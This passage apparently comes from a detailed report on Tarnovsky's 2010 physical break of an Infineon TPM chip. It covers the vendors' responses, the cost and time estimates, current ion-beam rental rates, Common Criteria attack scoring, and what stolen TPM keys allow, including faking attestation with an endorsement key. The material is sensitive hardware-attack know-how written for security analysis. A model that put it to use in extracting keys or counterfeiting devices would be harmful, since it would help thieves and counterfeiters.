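Microsoft had a direct stake because BitLocker can use a TPM. The week after the conference, its Windows blog published *Black Hat TPM Hack and BitLocker*, which *Microsoft Defends BitLocker, Issues SP2 Updates* (Leffall, 2010) attributes to Paul Cooke. Cooke wrote that the attack required physical possession of the PC, specialised equipment and a close knowledge of semiconductor design, and that it posed "a very low risk in practice". He still recommended using a TPM.

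Cooke also suggested that users require a personal identification number (PIN) at start-up. In its simplest configuration, BitLocker gets the disk key from the TPM without any input from the user, so a thief who can read the chip needs nothing else. Cooke explained that Microsoft had designed Windows 7 with the possibility of a compromised TPM in mind, and had changed BitLocker's cryptography for its "enhanced PIN" setting. An attacker who had extracted the secret from the chip would still have to find the PIN.

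The protection then depends on the PIN's length and complexity, as Cooke acknowledged. A working TPM can slow down repeated guesses, but an attacker who has copied its secret can test them at full speed on another computer. A computer could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs very quickly, though a long PIN that mixes letters and digits could make the search impractical.

Microsoft's answer was more useful to customers than Infineon's because it did not depend on the attack being rare. It also supports Infineon's claim that specialists already knew about the danger, since Microsoft's engineers had planned for a broken TPM before Tarnovsky demonstrated one. But Microsoft's advice helped only people who used BitLocker and were willing to type a PIN at every startup.

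The security community was more enthusiastic. Jeff Moss, who founded Black Hat and sat on an advisory council to the US Department of Homeland Security, called the work "amazing" and told Robertson it was "sort of doing the impossible". His conference had hosted the talk, so he had some interest in it seeming important. Joe Grand, a hardware hacker who attended the talk, said the work showed that people should reconsider their assumptions about security. Grand's conclusion fits the evidence better. Chip specialists had known that such an attack was possible, but many of their customers had not, and Tarnovsky had now shown it in public.

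### How far the method reaches

Tarnovsky told Robertson that his technique would work on the entire family of Infineon chips with the same design. This is the best-supported part of his claim that the attack works on other chips, since chips in the family share so much hardware. According to *hacker extracts crypto key from tpm*, he needed only about six more hours after his work on the TPM to get the licence key from an Xbox chip. An attacker would still need to do some new work on each chip in the family, because the mesh varies between designs and products run different software.

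In February 2010 Tarnovsky told Wilson that he believed similar attacks would work on other manufacturers' chips, but that he had not tried them. His team had already broken an ST mesh, but getting through a mesh is only one step towards reading a chip's memory. The checklist he showed at the talk nevertheless covered the processor types common in chips from ST, Infineon, NXP and Atmel.

By March 2011 his team sounded more confident, and IOActive wrote that its techniques applied to all chips from any manufacturer with features below 200 nanometres. But those techniques solved only the practical problems of working on a small chip. Each manufacturer's mesh, memory encryption and software traps are different, and IOActive did not claim to have a general way to get past them.

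Tarnovsky's DEF CON talk on 27 July 2012 was the natural test of the wider claim because it concerned a TPM from another company. In the abstract, he promised a silicon-level analysis of an ST chip and wrote that he would show "once more" how insecure such devices were. He did not state there what he extracted from the chip or how long he needed. The part number is also uncertain, since the title has ST19WP18 and the text has ST19WL18P. No slides or written account of the results appear to be public.

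Tarnovsky probably had some success against a second manufacturer's TPM, since he would hardly have announced the demonstration otherwise. The talk does not show that he could read that chip's keys. The demonstration also did not test other makers' TPMs or newer chips in which the bus no longer carries unencrypted data.

### The SLE 78 and Integrity Guard

Infineon already had such a chip. Laackmann told heise Security that a new generation of TPMs used the SLE 78 family, although few devices contained them yet. Infineon called the security design of this family Integrity Guard. Infineon (2008) described its first principle as "no plain data is available on the chip".

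An SLE 78 has two processor units instead of one. Data stays encrypted in the memories, in the caches and on the buses, and each unit calculates on the encrypted values with its own secret key. The units continuously check each other's results, and if these disagree, the chip can raise an alarm and stop the operation. The table compares the two designs at the steps of Tarnovsky's attack that matter most.

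| Step of the attack | SLE 66PE | SLE 78, as Infineon describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Record the bus next to the processor core | The needles pick up readable instructions and data | The needles pick up encrypted data |
| Force a wire or glitch the processor | The processor may carry on with a wrong value | The two units compare results and can stop the chip |
| Make the processor read out its memory | The encryption unit decrypts each byte on its way to the core | The data stays encrypted all the way into the core |

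The design removes the unencrypted stretch of bus that Tarnovsky had looked for, but other targets remain. The chip has to hold its encryption keys, and a program that answers a card reader has to send information the reader can understand. An attacker who disturbed both units in the same way might still make the chip reveal too much, so the design depends on Infineon's comparison check as well as its encryption.

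Most of the public case for Integrity Guard comes from Infineon. Deutscher Zukunftspreis' *Integrity Guard* (2012), a page about the design's nomination for a German innovation prize, repeats a description the company supplied and quotes praise from TÜViT, a German testing laboratory that evaluated the technology. The German information security office certified the SLE 78, as Infineon (2010) announced on 15 June.

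That announcement came four months after Tarnovsky's talk, but the new chip was not a response to it. Infineon's engineers began work on Integrity Guard in 2005, and the company launched the SLE 78 in November 2008, fifteen months before the talk, with volume production planned for early 2009. Infineon (2009) reported in November of that year that the contactless version was already going through certification. The certificate announced in June 2010 covered that version, so the evaluation had started before Tarnovsky told Infineon about his attack.

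But Infineon was responding to attackers in general. In its 2008 announcement, it cited the growing variety and effectiveness of attacks on chip cards. Marcus Janke, who later spoke alongside Laackmann, joined the project in 2005 to bring in the latest findings about attack methods.

This history supports Laackmann's claim that Tarnovsky had told Infineon nothing new about the weakness. It also shows that the company understood the problem for years while still selling chips that had it. In its publicity for the new design, Infineon (2011) accurately described the weakness Tarnovsky had exploited, saying that conventional security chips decrypt their data for processing, which "exposes it to hacker attacks".

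Selling both designs made commercial sense. Infineon aimed the SLE 78 at payment cards and government identity documents, such as the new German identity card, which is valid for ten years. Attack methods improve over that time, and the holder cannot easily replace the chip. Infineon could consider the older design adequate for an office PC with a shorter working life. Its announcements of the SLE 78 between 2008 and 2010 do not mention TPMs, so a PC buyer who read them would not have learned that the company had a stronger design than the one in its TPMs.

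### What owners of existing chips received

Infineon does not appear to have issued a customer notice or recall because of the 2010 attack. Its only known response was its statements to journalists, and it seems to have made no later public statement about Tarnovsky's work. It may have written privately to computer manufacturers, its direct customers.

Infineon did publish a notice, *Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, about a later weakness in how some of its products generated RSA keys. The company wrote that the researchers had informed it in advance and that it had immediately told affected customers and offered ways to reduce the risk. An attacker could exploit that weakness mathematically without opening a chip, and a software update could correct it, but no update could encrypt the unprotected wires in an SLE 66. Recalling the chips would have meant replacing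 a component on the motherboards of a very large number of computers to stop an attack that, as far as the public record shows, one person outside Infineon had carried out.

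## How much time and money the break took

Tarnovsky spent about six months on the break. He estimated that such a job would cost about $200,000 commercially, and said that once he had worked out the method, he could get into another chip in six or seven hours. Nearly all the known figures are his own estimates, reported in the press. Nobody has published a bill, a laboratory log or a timed repeat of the attack.

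### Six months or nine

Most reports of the talk give six months for the break. Robertson wrote that Tarnovsky needed that long to figure out the attack, and GCN and Security Magazine's *It's a Black Hat Day with All the Black News* give the same figure. Only Wilson wrote "about nine months". Both figures could be right if Wilson counted from Tarnovsky's first look at the chip and the others counted months of steady work, but no source explains the difference.

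In March 2011, his team at IOActive wrote that it had spent four of the six months on practical obstacles common to all chips with features below 200 nanometres, and then about two on the analysis itself. The team had a reason to favour this split, because it was arguing that people gave the Infineon chip too much credit for the delay. It was also recalling the work a year later, in a post that wrongly dates the talk to 2009. The six-month total still agrees with most press reports, so it is the better-supported figure.

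None of these accounts gives working hours. Tarnovsky may have worked long hours, since an English article that the Russian hacker magazine Xakep (2010) reposted two days after the talk says he spent almost every waking moment hacking chips. Even at forty hours a week, six months come to about 1,040 hours, some 160 times what he said he needed for the next chip.

### What the dollar figures refer to

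Reporters disagreed about what the $200,000 covered. GCN reported it as what the reverse engineering would cost commercially. *hacker extracts crypto key from tpm* describes it as the investment in laboratory equipment, and IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Security Codes* also says Tarnovsky needed about $200,000 "in lab equipment alone". Tarnovsky probably gave one number, which the reporters understood differently.

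GCN's version fits the other evidence better. According to the Xakep article, Tarnovsky owned a focused ion beam workstation, and such a machine cost $250,000 used. If so, $200,000 would not have paid for the most important tool in his laboratory, let alone the probing station and the microscopes, though he may have bought his machine for less.

Wilson reported that electron microscope time cost $350 an hour. He probably meant the ion beam workstation, which GCN also took for an electron microscope. An hourly price suggests that Tarnovsky rented the machine, which conflicts with the Xakep article. MIT Technology Review shows the workstation among his tools but doesn't mention who owned it, and in his slides he only tells readers to find access to one. Even if he was only quoting the going rate, $350 an hour is a reasonable price for an attacker who doesn't own a machine. At that rate, a used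 workstation costs as much as about 714 hours of rental, or eighteen weeks of full-time use, before maintenance.

Another figure, $70,000, covers only the microscope, not the whole break, and has no known source. It appears in LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference*, which reproduces a PC World article that is no longer online. The earliest dated copy seems to be a blog post of 12 February 2010, *"Unhackable" Infineon Chip Physically Cracked*. Both copies give the figure in brackets as the retail price of an "electronic microscope", and neither attributes it to Tarnovsky. Robertson's story, which the PC World article quotes, contains no price. The PC World writer may have looked up the price of an ordinary scanning electron microscope instead of an ion beam workstation.

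### Three separate costs

An attacker spends time and money learning the technique, breaking a particular design for the first time, and opening each additional chip of that design. The press reports mostly did not separate the first two.

| Cost | How often the attacker pays it | Time, according to Tarnovsky or his team |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to work on chips with features below 200 nm | Once | About 4 months |
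| First break of a design | Once for each design | About 2 months |
| Each further chip of that design | Every time | 6 to 7 hours |

It is unclear whether the $200,000 includes the time spent learning to handle small chips. A commercial laboratory would already know how, so its price might cover only the first break of the design. But Tarnovsky may have been pricing his own six months. His former pay can be used as a rough check. According to *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All*, a profile of him, he was earning about $245,000 a year in salary and bonuses when NDS dismissed him. Half a year at that rate is $122,500, which leaves $77,500 of the $200,000, enough for about 220 hours on the workstation at $350 an hour.

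Two months of pay would come to about $41,000. The remaining $159,000 would buy some 450 hours of machine time, which is more than two months of ordinary working weeks. The $200,000 therefore fits six months of work better than two, unless it includes a generous margin for overheads and profit. If it covered six months, a laboratory that already had the technique could break the design for much less, perhaps a third of the price if the money was spread evenly over the months.

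The cost of a further chip follows from Tarnovsky's other two figures. If every hour is microscope time, six hours at $350 cost $2,100 and seven cost $2,450. Spreading the first job over all the chips that the attacker opens gives the average:

average cost per chip = $200,000 ÷ number of chips + cost of one repeat

| Chips opened | Share of the first job | One repeat | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
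| 1 | $200,000 | $2,100–2,450 | About $202,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $2,100–2,450 | About $22,300 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $2,100–2,450 | About $4,300 |

The formula includes the repeat cost for the first chip as well, which makes almost no difference beyond a few chips. After roughly 90 chips, the attacker has spent more on repeats than on the original research. The average cost per chip keeps falling after that, but it never drops below the cost of one repeat, because someone still has to put each chip under the beam.

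The six or seven hours are the least certain number in this calculation. Tarnovsky is the only source for them, and GCN does not specify whether they include removing the package, repairing the mesh and placing the needles, or only some of these steps. The six extra hours he reportedly needed for the Xbox 360 licence key may be another version of the same remark. If they refer to a separate job, they are the closest thing to a measured repeat of the break, though on a different product from the same family.

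### What the figures leave out

The largest omission from these figures is Tarnovsky's earlier experience. By his account, his laboratory at NDS began without any fancy equipment, and it grew over his decade there. He had also examined Infineon's older SLE66C160S and SLE66C320S chips (Tarnovsky 2008), which were used in mobile-phone SIM cards and Gemplus smart cards. His slides of July 2009 described that generation as "Easily probed" and "Easily glitched". He had therefore practised much of the attack on easier chips before he reached the SLE 66PE, and he spent the six months mainly on what was new. A beginner with the same $200,000 would probably have needed years.

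Tarnovsky lost little money on the chips he ruined, because he bought them cheaply, from Chinese manufacturers according to Security Magazine. But each failed attempt uses machine time and labour. If an attacker succeeds with only half of the chips, each success costs twice as much, or $4,200 to $4,900 at his rates. Nobody has published Tarnovsky's success rate on intact chips. The rate matters even more to an attacker who has only one chip with the keys he wants.

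The repeat cost of $2,100 to $2,450 also leaves out wages. At his former NDS salary, Tarnovsky's time was worth about $118 an hour, which would bring the cost to between $2,800 and $3,300. However, the estimate charges too much for the work done on a probing station or in a chemical bath, which doesn't cost $350 an hour. Since one error lowers the estimate and the other raises it, the true cost of a repeat was probably still in the low thousands of dollars.

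The hourly price of renting the machine also does not cover the optical microscopes, the probing station or the recording electronics. An attacker starting from nothing would have to buy them or find a laboratory that has them all, though he could reuse them on every later chip.

### Why the first break is a poor measure of the defence

Infineon based its defense on how hard the attack was, which is a fair description of the first break. But that difficulty does little to protect a particular computer once someone has the method, because repeating the attack costs about one ninetieth as much as the original job.

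A manufacturer can force attackers to repeat some of the research by changing the layout in its next product. By IOActive's account, this would take an experienced team about two months, because the team would not have to repeat the four months of general learning. Chips already in computers would keep the old layout.

The time and money spent on the first break remain relevant as long as the method stays secret. Tarnovsky did not intend to publish it, so in February 2010 any other attacker still had to do most of the research. GCN judged that the attack was too complex to be likely to become common soon. But a rival would have the advantage of knowing that the attack worked and that the processor core was the place to aim for. IOActive later publicly listed the practical obstacles and the chip's weak points. Someone could also avoid repeating the research by hiring a person who knew the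 method, or by paying that person to open chips.

A company deciding whether to design a chip this way needs to know how much time and money the first break took, because that indicates roughly how long the design will last against capable attackers. Someone choosing where to keep a valuable key needs to know how much a repeat takes, and usually can't know whether anybody has already done the first break, as Infineon's own researchers apparently had.

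### What has become cheaper since 2010

Renting an ion beam now costs less than the $350 an hour that Tarnovsky gave. Several American universities publish their workstation rates for outside companies, including Virginia Tech in *Instrument Rates* (2025), Utah Nanofab in *Electron Microscopy & Surface Analysis Lab Rates* (2025) and Clemson University in *Billing Rates* for the 2026/27 financial year. The Molecular Analysis Facility at the University of Washington and the University of North Texas charge more. The table gives each laboratory's highest daytime rate without an operator.

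| Laboratory | Per hour | Six to seven hours |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech | $102 | $612–714 |
| Utah Nanofab | $144 | $864–1,008 |
| Clemson University | $175 | $1,050–1,225 |
| Molecular Analysis Facility | $286 | $1,716–2,002 |
| University of North Texas | $327 | $1,962–2,289 |
| Tarnovsky's figure, 2010 | $350 | $2,100–2,450 |

The real fall is larger than the table shows, because American prices in general have risen by roughly half since 2010, so $350 then corresponds to more than $500 now. Utah charges half price at night, $72 an hour, so seven hours there cost $504. Academic users from outside pay $72 an hour at Virginia Tech and $93 at the University of Washington. Virginia Tech charges commercial customers another $92 an hour for help from staff, and the University of North Texas's top price of $491 equals its rate for the machine alone plus the $164 it charges for technical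 assistance.

The comparison is imperfect because Tarnovsky did not specify what his $350 included, and a commercial laboratory that repairs circuits for chip companies may charge more than a university. University staff would also see what a customer was doing. New customers have to register, and Utah charges those from off campus a set-up fee. These workstations are used mostly for materials research, and a price list does not show whether a laboratory would let a customer power up a chip inside the vacuum chamber, as Tarnovsky's team had to do.

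Other parts of the work have also become easier. In 2013 Janke and Laackmann, in *25 Jahre Chipkartenangriffe*, described an electron microscope that scans a chip automatically, positions it to within 50 nanometres and records where each picture belongs. Tarnovsky had aligned his pictures by hand in Photoshop. Janke and Laackmann also described probing stations that typically used a laser to guide five needles onto a chip at once and could reach signals on chips with features below 65 nanometres. By then, ion beams could work on 22-nanometre chips with ten layers of metal.

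Such tools are more than sufficient for an SLE 66PE, which has larger features and fewer layers. An attacker today could probably repeat Tarnovsky's project in less time and for less money, though nobody appears to have published an attempt. Skilled labor has not become cheaper in the same way. An operator on Tarnovsky's old salary would cost more per hour than the machine at Virginia Tech's rate.

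## What the chip's security certificate had promised

Infineon defended its chip by pointing to independent tests, probably meaning evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for checking the security of products. A laboratory examines the product and a government agency certifies the result. In Germany that agency is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which certified Infineon's TPM on 20 November 2009, less than eleven weeks before Tarnovsky's talk. BSI also published a report that includes the strength of attacker the chip should withstand.

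### How an evaluation works

The manufacturer first writes a security target, which describes the product and lists the protections it should provide. It can base this on a protection profile, a set of requirements for one type of product. Noller based the target for the SLB 9635 on the Trusted Computing Group's profile for TPMs. A laboratory recognised by the agency then tests the product against the target. For Infineon's chips this was TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜViT). BSI checks that the result is comparable with other evaluations and issues the certificate.

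A certificate contains two grades that buyers can easily confuse. The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7, measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product and its development. At higher levels, the manufacturer must supply more detailed and more formal design documents, and the laboratory checks more of them. A high EAL gives more confidence that the product does what its security target describes.

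The vulnerability grade shows how capable an attacker the product should resist, on a scale of basic, enhanced-basic, moderate and high. BSI evaluated the TPM under version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, in which the code AVA_VAN.4 stands for moderate and AVA_VAN.5 for high. It evaluated the SLE 66PE smart-card chips under the older version 2.3, in which AVA_VLA.4 stands for high. A plus sign after the EAL means the manufacturer chose some requirements stricter than the level demands. An ordinary EAL4 evaluation under version 3.1 covers only enhanced-basic attackers, but the TPM's EAL4+ evaluation included the next grade up, moderate.

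### The TPM and its parent chip

Two weeks after certifying the TPM, BSI certified the SLE66CX680PE, the smart-card controller from which Infineon had derived the TPM, and four versions of the controller with less memory. The table compares the reports on the TPM (BSI, 2009) and the controller (BSI, 2009).

| | TPM (SLB 9635) | Smart-card controller (SLE66CX680PE) |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate date | 20 November 2009 | 3 December 2009 |
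| Assurance level | EAL4+ | EAL5+ |
| Vulnerability grade | AVA_VAN.4 (moderate) | AVA_VLA.4 (high) |
| Parts covered | Chip, firmware and documentation | Chip, Infineon's own firmware and optional cryptographic libraries, but not the card's software |
| Attack tests described | Software attacks, laser, power and other side-channel measurements | Physical tampering with "highly sophisticated equipment" |

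The TPM therefore had a lower vulnerability grade than the chip it came from, probably because of its protection profile. Infineon's later TPMs, which BSI certified in reports from 2014, 2015 and 2018, also follow TPM profiles and have the same lower grade. Neither 2009 certificate covers the SLE66CLX360PE, which may be the chip Tarnovsky opened.

In its report on the TPM, BSI lists a security function that "resists physical manipulation and physical probing" by responding automatically, so that the chip's protections always remain in force. Tarnovsky's break would disprove that promise if it stood alone, but the vulnerability grade limits it to attackers of moderate potential.

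TÜViT repeated a large part of Infineon's tests, with 132,921 checked instructions, and ran twelve automated tests of its own. It then tried to break the chip and found that no attack of moderate potential succeeded. BSI lists an oscilloscope and a laser among the equipment for these attempts, but no probing station or focused ion beam. TÜViT may still have drawn on what it knew about the hardware, since it also evaluated the smart-card chips. The report has no specific warning about invasive attacks.

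The evaluation of the smart-card controller included more work on physical attacks. TÜViT had attacked an earlier certified version with sophisticated equipment. Because the hardware had not changed, it reviewed those results and added some new attacks. BSI rated the chip's protection against snooping and its data encryption as "high", and required card developers to follow Infineon's guidance on writing secure software for the chip.

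Buyers outside Germany could rely on less of the certificate. By January 2009, 26 countries had agreed to recognise each other's certificates, but only for requirements up to those of EAL4. BSI noted that this excluded AVA_VAN.4, so the agreement did not require an American agency, for example, to accept the finding that the TPM resisted moderate attackers.

Infineon disclosed the grade, though not prominently. In the press release that called the tests the "most stringent" for PC security, Infineon (2009) also gave the TPM's level as "moderate". The company reported that CESG, the British government's authority on information security, had found the chip suitable for data classified RESTRICTED, a low classification. A careful reader could have concluded that Infineon was not offering the TPM to protect a state's most valuable secrets.

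### What changed after the talk

BSI does not appear to have withdrawn any certificate because of Tarnovsky's attack, and it continued to certify members of the SLE 66PE family at EAL5+ with the same high vulnerability grade. But the reports it published after the talk contain a new kind of warning.

In June 2010, BSI certified two smaller smart-card chips, the SLE66CX162PE and SLE66CX80PE, whose hardware had not changed since 2008 (BSI, 2010). It warned of a "possible probing attack on not encrypted CPU BUS lines", the weakness that Tarnovsky had used. Developers who wanted resistance against high attack potential had to add countermeasures in software, and the evaluators of the finished card had to check them. BSI recommended that developers turn on features that insert random delays and dummy operations or confuse the traffic on the bus. These features make a recording harder to interpret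 but leave the wires unencrypted.

BSI (2010) repeated the warning in October for the SLE66CLX1600PE and related chips, including contactless ones. The December 2009 report on the SLE66CX680PE has no such warning, but all three reports refer developers to the same March 2009 edition of Infineon's programming manual, which may already have described the problem.

The June report also limited how long other evaluators could rely on its results. A card maker usually has only its own software evaluated and uses the chip's existing results for the rest, a procedure called composite evaluation. For cards that needed high resistance, BSI approved the chip's results only until the end of 2010, and only if nobody published an attack. The October report has no such time limit.

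TÜViT finished the June evaluation three and a half months after the talk, which suggests that BSI was responding to it. But BSI's warning does not mention Tarnovsky, and Laackmann said that the possibility of such an attack had come up in an earlier evaluation. It is also possible that BSI was making public a condition that card developers already knew about.

BSI changed its standard wording on validity in the same period. In 2009 it wrote that a certified product's resistance to new attacks "can be re-assessed if required". In its 2010 reports it wrote "needs to be re-assessed", and in October it suggested doing so about once a year. The new wording probably came from a general revision of the report form, whose version number had also changed. BSI later printed an end date on the certificate itself. The 2015 certificate for one of Infineon's newer TPMs was valid until April 2020.

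### How evaluators score an attack

Evaluators use a points system to decide whether an attack is beyond an attacker with moderate or high attack potential. European certification agencies developed the version for smart cards with chip makers and laboratories, and published it in the Joint Interpretation Library series. Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) makes this version mandatory for certificates on smart cards and similar devices. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) has since made it part of the European Union's own certification scheme.

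Evaluators score each attack in two phases. Identification is the effort of developing the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation is the effort of repeating it on another chip, assuming a different person does so with full written instructions. The table shows the points for the main steps on each scale, with identification first.

| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
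| Time | Under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8 |
| Expertise | Proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, expert in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5 |
| Number of chips | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | Standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several bespoke types 7/8 |
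| Open samples | 0 to 6, identification only |

"Open samples" are chips whose secrets the evaluator already knows, or on which the evaluator can run software without the recommended countermeasures. A focused ion beam counts as bespoke equipment and a probing station as specialised equipment. Money is not a separate factor, and an attacker who rents a machine gets the same points as one who owns it.

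The evaluators add the scores from the two phases. Under thresholds given by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, a product is graded "moderate" if the easiest successful attack scores at least 25 points, and "high" if it scores at least 31. A score of 21 to 24 means that the product resists only enhanced-basic attackers, and 16 to 20 only basic ones. Anything lower earns no rating.

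The 2013 edition is a reasonable guide to practice in 2010. Slides from the 2012 CARDIS conference describe the March 2009 version as current, and the 2013 edition's list of changes shows no revision of the points after that date. The thresholds are less certain for the smart-card certificates, because the document has separate ranges for versions 2 and 3 of the Common Criteria. Applying the current threshold of 31 points to those certificates assumes that "high" started at the same number under the older version.

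### Scoring Tarnovsky's attack

No evaluator has published a score for Tarnovsky's attack. The table gives an estimate from the reported facts, with the plausible range in brackets.

| Factor | First break (identification) | Points | Repeat (exploitation) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two to six months | 5 | Six to seven hours | 3 (3–4) |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 (5–7) | Expert following instructions | 4 (2–4) |
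| Knowledge of the chip | Public | 0 (0–2) | Already in the instructions | 0 |
| Number of chips | Perhaps 30 to 100 | 2 (1–3) | Under 10 | 0 (0–2) |
| Equipment | Ion beam | 5 (5–7) | Ion beam | 6 |
| Open samples | None | 0 | Not scored | – |
| **Total** | | **17 (16–24)** | | **13 (11–16)** |

The sum is 30 points, with a range from 27 to 40.

The time for the first break is the most certain entry. The scale ends at one month, so Tarnovsky gets 5 points whether evaluators count all six months or only the two that his team attributed to analysing the chip. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) adds a step for more than four months, worth only one extra point in the first phase. The time for a repeat comes from Tarnovsky's own account. If a different person needed several days, the score would rise by one point.

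Expertise is harder to judge. Evaluators give the top score only if an attack needs experts in strictly different fields. Tarnovsky worked on both hardware and software, so someone could argue for 7 points. In the repeat, written instructions replace much of his knowledge, and a proficient operator would earn only 2 points. But the 2024 edition counts the ability to run a focused ion beam as expert knowledge, which supports the 4 points in the table.

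The number of chips is a guess, because the press reported only that Tarnovsky went through many. Repeating the attack gets no points if he could open a new chip on nearly every attempt, but his success rate is unknown. The information he used probably counts as public, although he could have seen documents that Infineon supplied only to customers, which would add 2 points.

The equipment score depends mainly on whether Tarnovsky needed the electron microscope as well as the ion beam. Both are bespoke, and needing both would raise the first phase from 5 points to 7. Classing the ion beam as only specialised, because many universities own one, would not lower the score. He also used a probing station, and the rules treat clearly different specialised machines as bespoke when an attack requires them for different steps.

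Even the lowest total, 27, is above the 25 points that a moderate grade requires. On these figures, Tarnovsky's attack did not contradict the TPM's certificate, because BSI had never confirmed that the chip could resist an attacker of that strength. An expert who needs an ion beam in both phases starts with 20 points, and just under a week on the first break and just under a day on the repeat bring the total to 25. The moderate grade therefore provides little information about attacks with ion beams, which may be why the list of test equipment for the TPM includes no ion beam.

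The result for the smart-card chips is much closer. They had to resist attacks rated up to 30 points, and Tarnovsky's attack is estimated at exactly 30. If that estimate is right, the hardware fell one point short of its high grade. But if he used more than 100 chips, the total is 31 and the hardware met the grade. BSI's 2010 warnings also suggest that the hardware alone was not enough for a high grade, and that card makers had to supply part of the protection in software. Tarnovsky's attack on a chip without those countermeasures would not count against a finished card that had them.

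Two scoring rules could lower the result for either product. Evaluators have to rate the easiest successful attack, and someone may know an easier one than Tarnovsky's. An attack also gets no points for exploitation if the first break reveals a master key shared by all the chips, because the attacker can pass on the key. Tarnovsky's attack would then score only 17 points, which means resistance to basic attackers. This rule would not apply to the keys that protect a TPM's owner, because they are different on each chip.

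### A price or a promise

After the talk, IOActive wrote that a Common Criteria certificate "does not mean much to an attacker armed with current tools". Its example was the ST23, which had a coarse mesh but a recent EAL6+ certificate. The usual reply is that a certificate rates how difficult an attack is and does not claim that it is impossible. BSI's reports support this, since they grade a chip's resistance, confirm it only for the date of certification and exclude any warranty.

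The ST23's certificate should have meant that the chip could resist skilled physical attack, because an ordinary EAL6 evaluation under version 3.1 includes the high vulnerability grade. But evaluators score the whole path to the secret rather than the shield alone, and a chip with a coarse mesh can have strong defences underneath. IOActive did not report reading any data from an ST23.

But the points system gives manufacturers little reason to improve a mesh. If an attacker needs an ion beam to cross it, the attack scores the same for equipment and expertise whether the mesh is coarse or dense. A dense mesh raises the score only if it makes the attacker spend more time or use more chips. Extending the first break from three weeks to three months, for example, adds only 2 points.

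The break did not contradict the TPM's certificate, because Infineon had claimed only moderate resistance, which did not cover an expert with months of time and an ion beam workstation. The break is harder to reconcile with the certificate for the smart-card chips. CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, explained in a presentation on the scoring system that products graded AVA_VLA.4 must be secure against known attacks, and that powerful attacks are not necessarily costly. If Infineon's researchers had already carried out an attack like Tarnovsky's, as Laackmann indicated, it was a known attack, at least to Infineon. In that case, the certificate was sound only if the card's software made up for the unencrypted bus.

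Buyers also cannot see the exact score, because TÜViT's full evaluation reports are confidential and BSI publishes only the grade, which covers a range of scores. The manufacturer may challenge the laboratory's calculation before certification, and BSI settles any disagreement. This lets the manufacturer get mistakes corrected, but it also means that negotiation over one entry in the calculation could determine whether the score is 30 or 31, and therefore whether the grade is moderate or high.

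Evaluators also have limited time. The scoring document suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, half as long as Tarnovsky spent. Evaluators have advantages he lacked, including access to the design and to special samples, and they may estimate what the rest of an attack would require without completing it. Their figure is still an estimate, and nobody learns how accurate it was unless an outsider attempts the attack.

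According to the scoring document, distinguishing the first break from a repeat is essential for understanding an attack, but the grade depends only on the total score. In the estimate above, the first break accounts for 17 of the 30 points. A chip that was very hard to break the first time and easy afterwards could earn the same grade as one that was moderately hard to break every time.

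## What an attacker gains from one opened chip

Joerg Borchert of Infineon said that someone who opened a chip as Tarnovsky had was "just attacking one computer". This is true of the keys that a TPM keeps for its owner, because each chip holds different ones. But when a manufacturer puts the same firmware, licensing key or other data into every unit of a product line, an attacker who reads it from one unit has it for all of them. Since 2010, researchers have also found cheaper ways to reach TPM secrets, some of which don't require physical access to the computer.

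### Unique and shared secrets

Infineon sold SLE 66 chips for several kinds of product, and the value of one opened chip depends on which product it came from.

| What the attacker learns | Same on other chips? | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Disk key protected by a TPM | No | Reading one computer's disk |
| Storage Root Key | No | Decrypting every key that one TPM has stored outside itself |
| Endorsement or attestation key | No | Imitating one computer to a remote service |
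| Licensing key in an accessory or pay-TV card | Possibly | Making counterfeits |
| Firmware | Yes, in the same version | Looking for mistakes that affect every such chip |
| Layout of the mesh and bus | Yes, in the same design | Opening further chips in hours |

According to CBS News, Tarnovsky said his method could be used to pirate satellite-TV signals or to make Xbox controllers without paying Microsoft's licence fee. A counterfeiter would buy one genuine controller, open its chip and copy the secret inside into as many imitations as he could sell, spreading the cost of the first break over the whole production run.

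The damage depends on whether Microsoft gave every accessory the same secret, which is not clear from published accounts. If each accessory had its own secret, the console could in principle block the copied secret without harming other customers. If they all shared one, blocking it would also disable the genuine accessories. Microsoft told reporters only that accessories that circumvent its security are not certified under its safety and compliance standards.

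Pay-TV operators face a similar problem. Clones of a single subscriber's card all carry the same identity, so the operator can cancel that subscription once it notices them. If an attacker extracts a secret shared by all the cards, the operator probably has to replace every card.

Tarnovsky also told CBS News that someone could use the technique to read text messages and e-mail from a lost or stolen phone. As with the laptop, the attacker gets one owner's data and has to repeat the attack to get another's.

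### What a TPM's keys allow

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, describes the consequences of losing each of a TPM's main keys. The paper is about a mathematical flaw in later Infineon chips, but the consequences are the same if an attacker reads the keys with needles.

The Storage Root Key opens the most, because the data it decrypts include the TPM's sealed secrets and its Attestation Identity Keys.

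Nemec and colleagues thought that this key would defeat BitLocker even with a PIN, but they did not test this. Researchers who later extracted the full contents of a different kind of TPM found that the attacker still has to guess the PIN, as Microsoft had said in 2010, because BitLocker encrypts its key with the PIN as well as sealing it to the TPM. They also found that a comparable Linux tool, systemd-cryptenroll, relied entirely on the TPM to enforce the PIN, so someone who had broken the TPM could unlock the disk without the PIN.

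Nemec and colleagues note that an attacker with a stolen Attestation Identity Key could run modified software "without being noticed" by the remote system that checks the computer's reports. The Endorsement Key is even more useful because it is used to authenticate new attestation keys. An attacker can generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, use the stolen Endorsement Key to pass it off as a genuine TPM's, and gain the trust of a company network.

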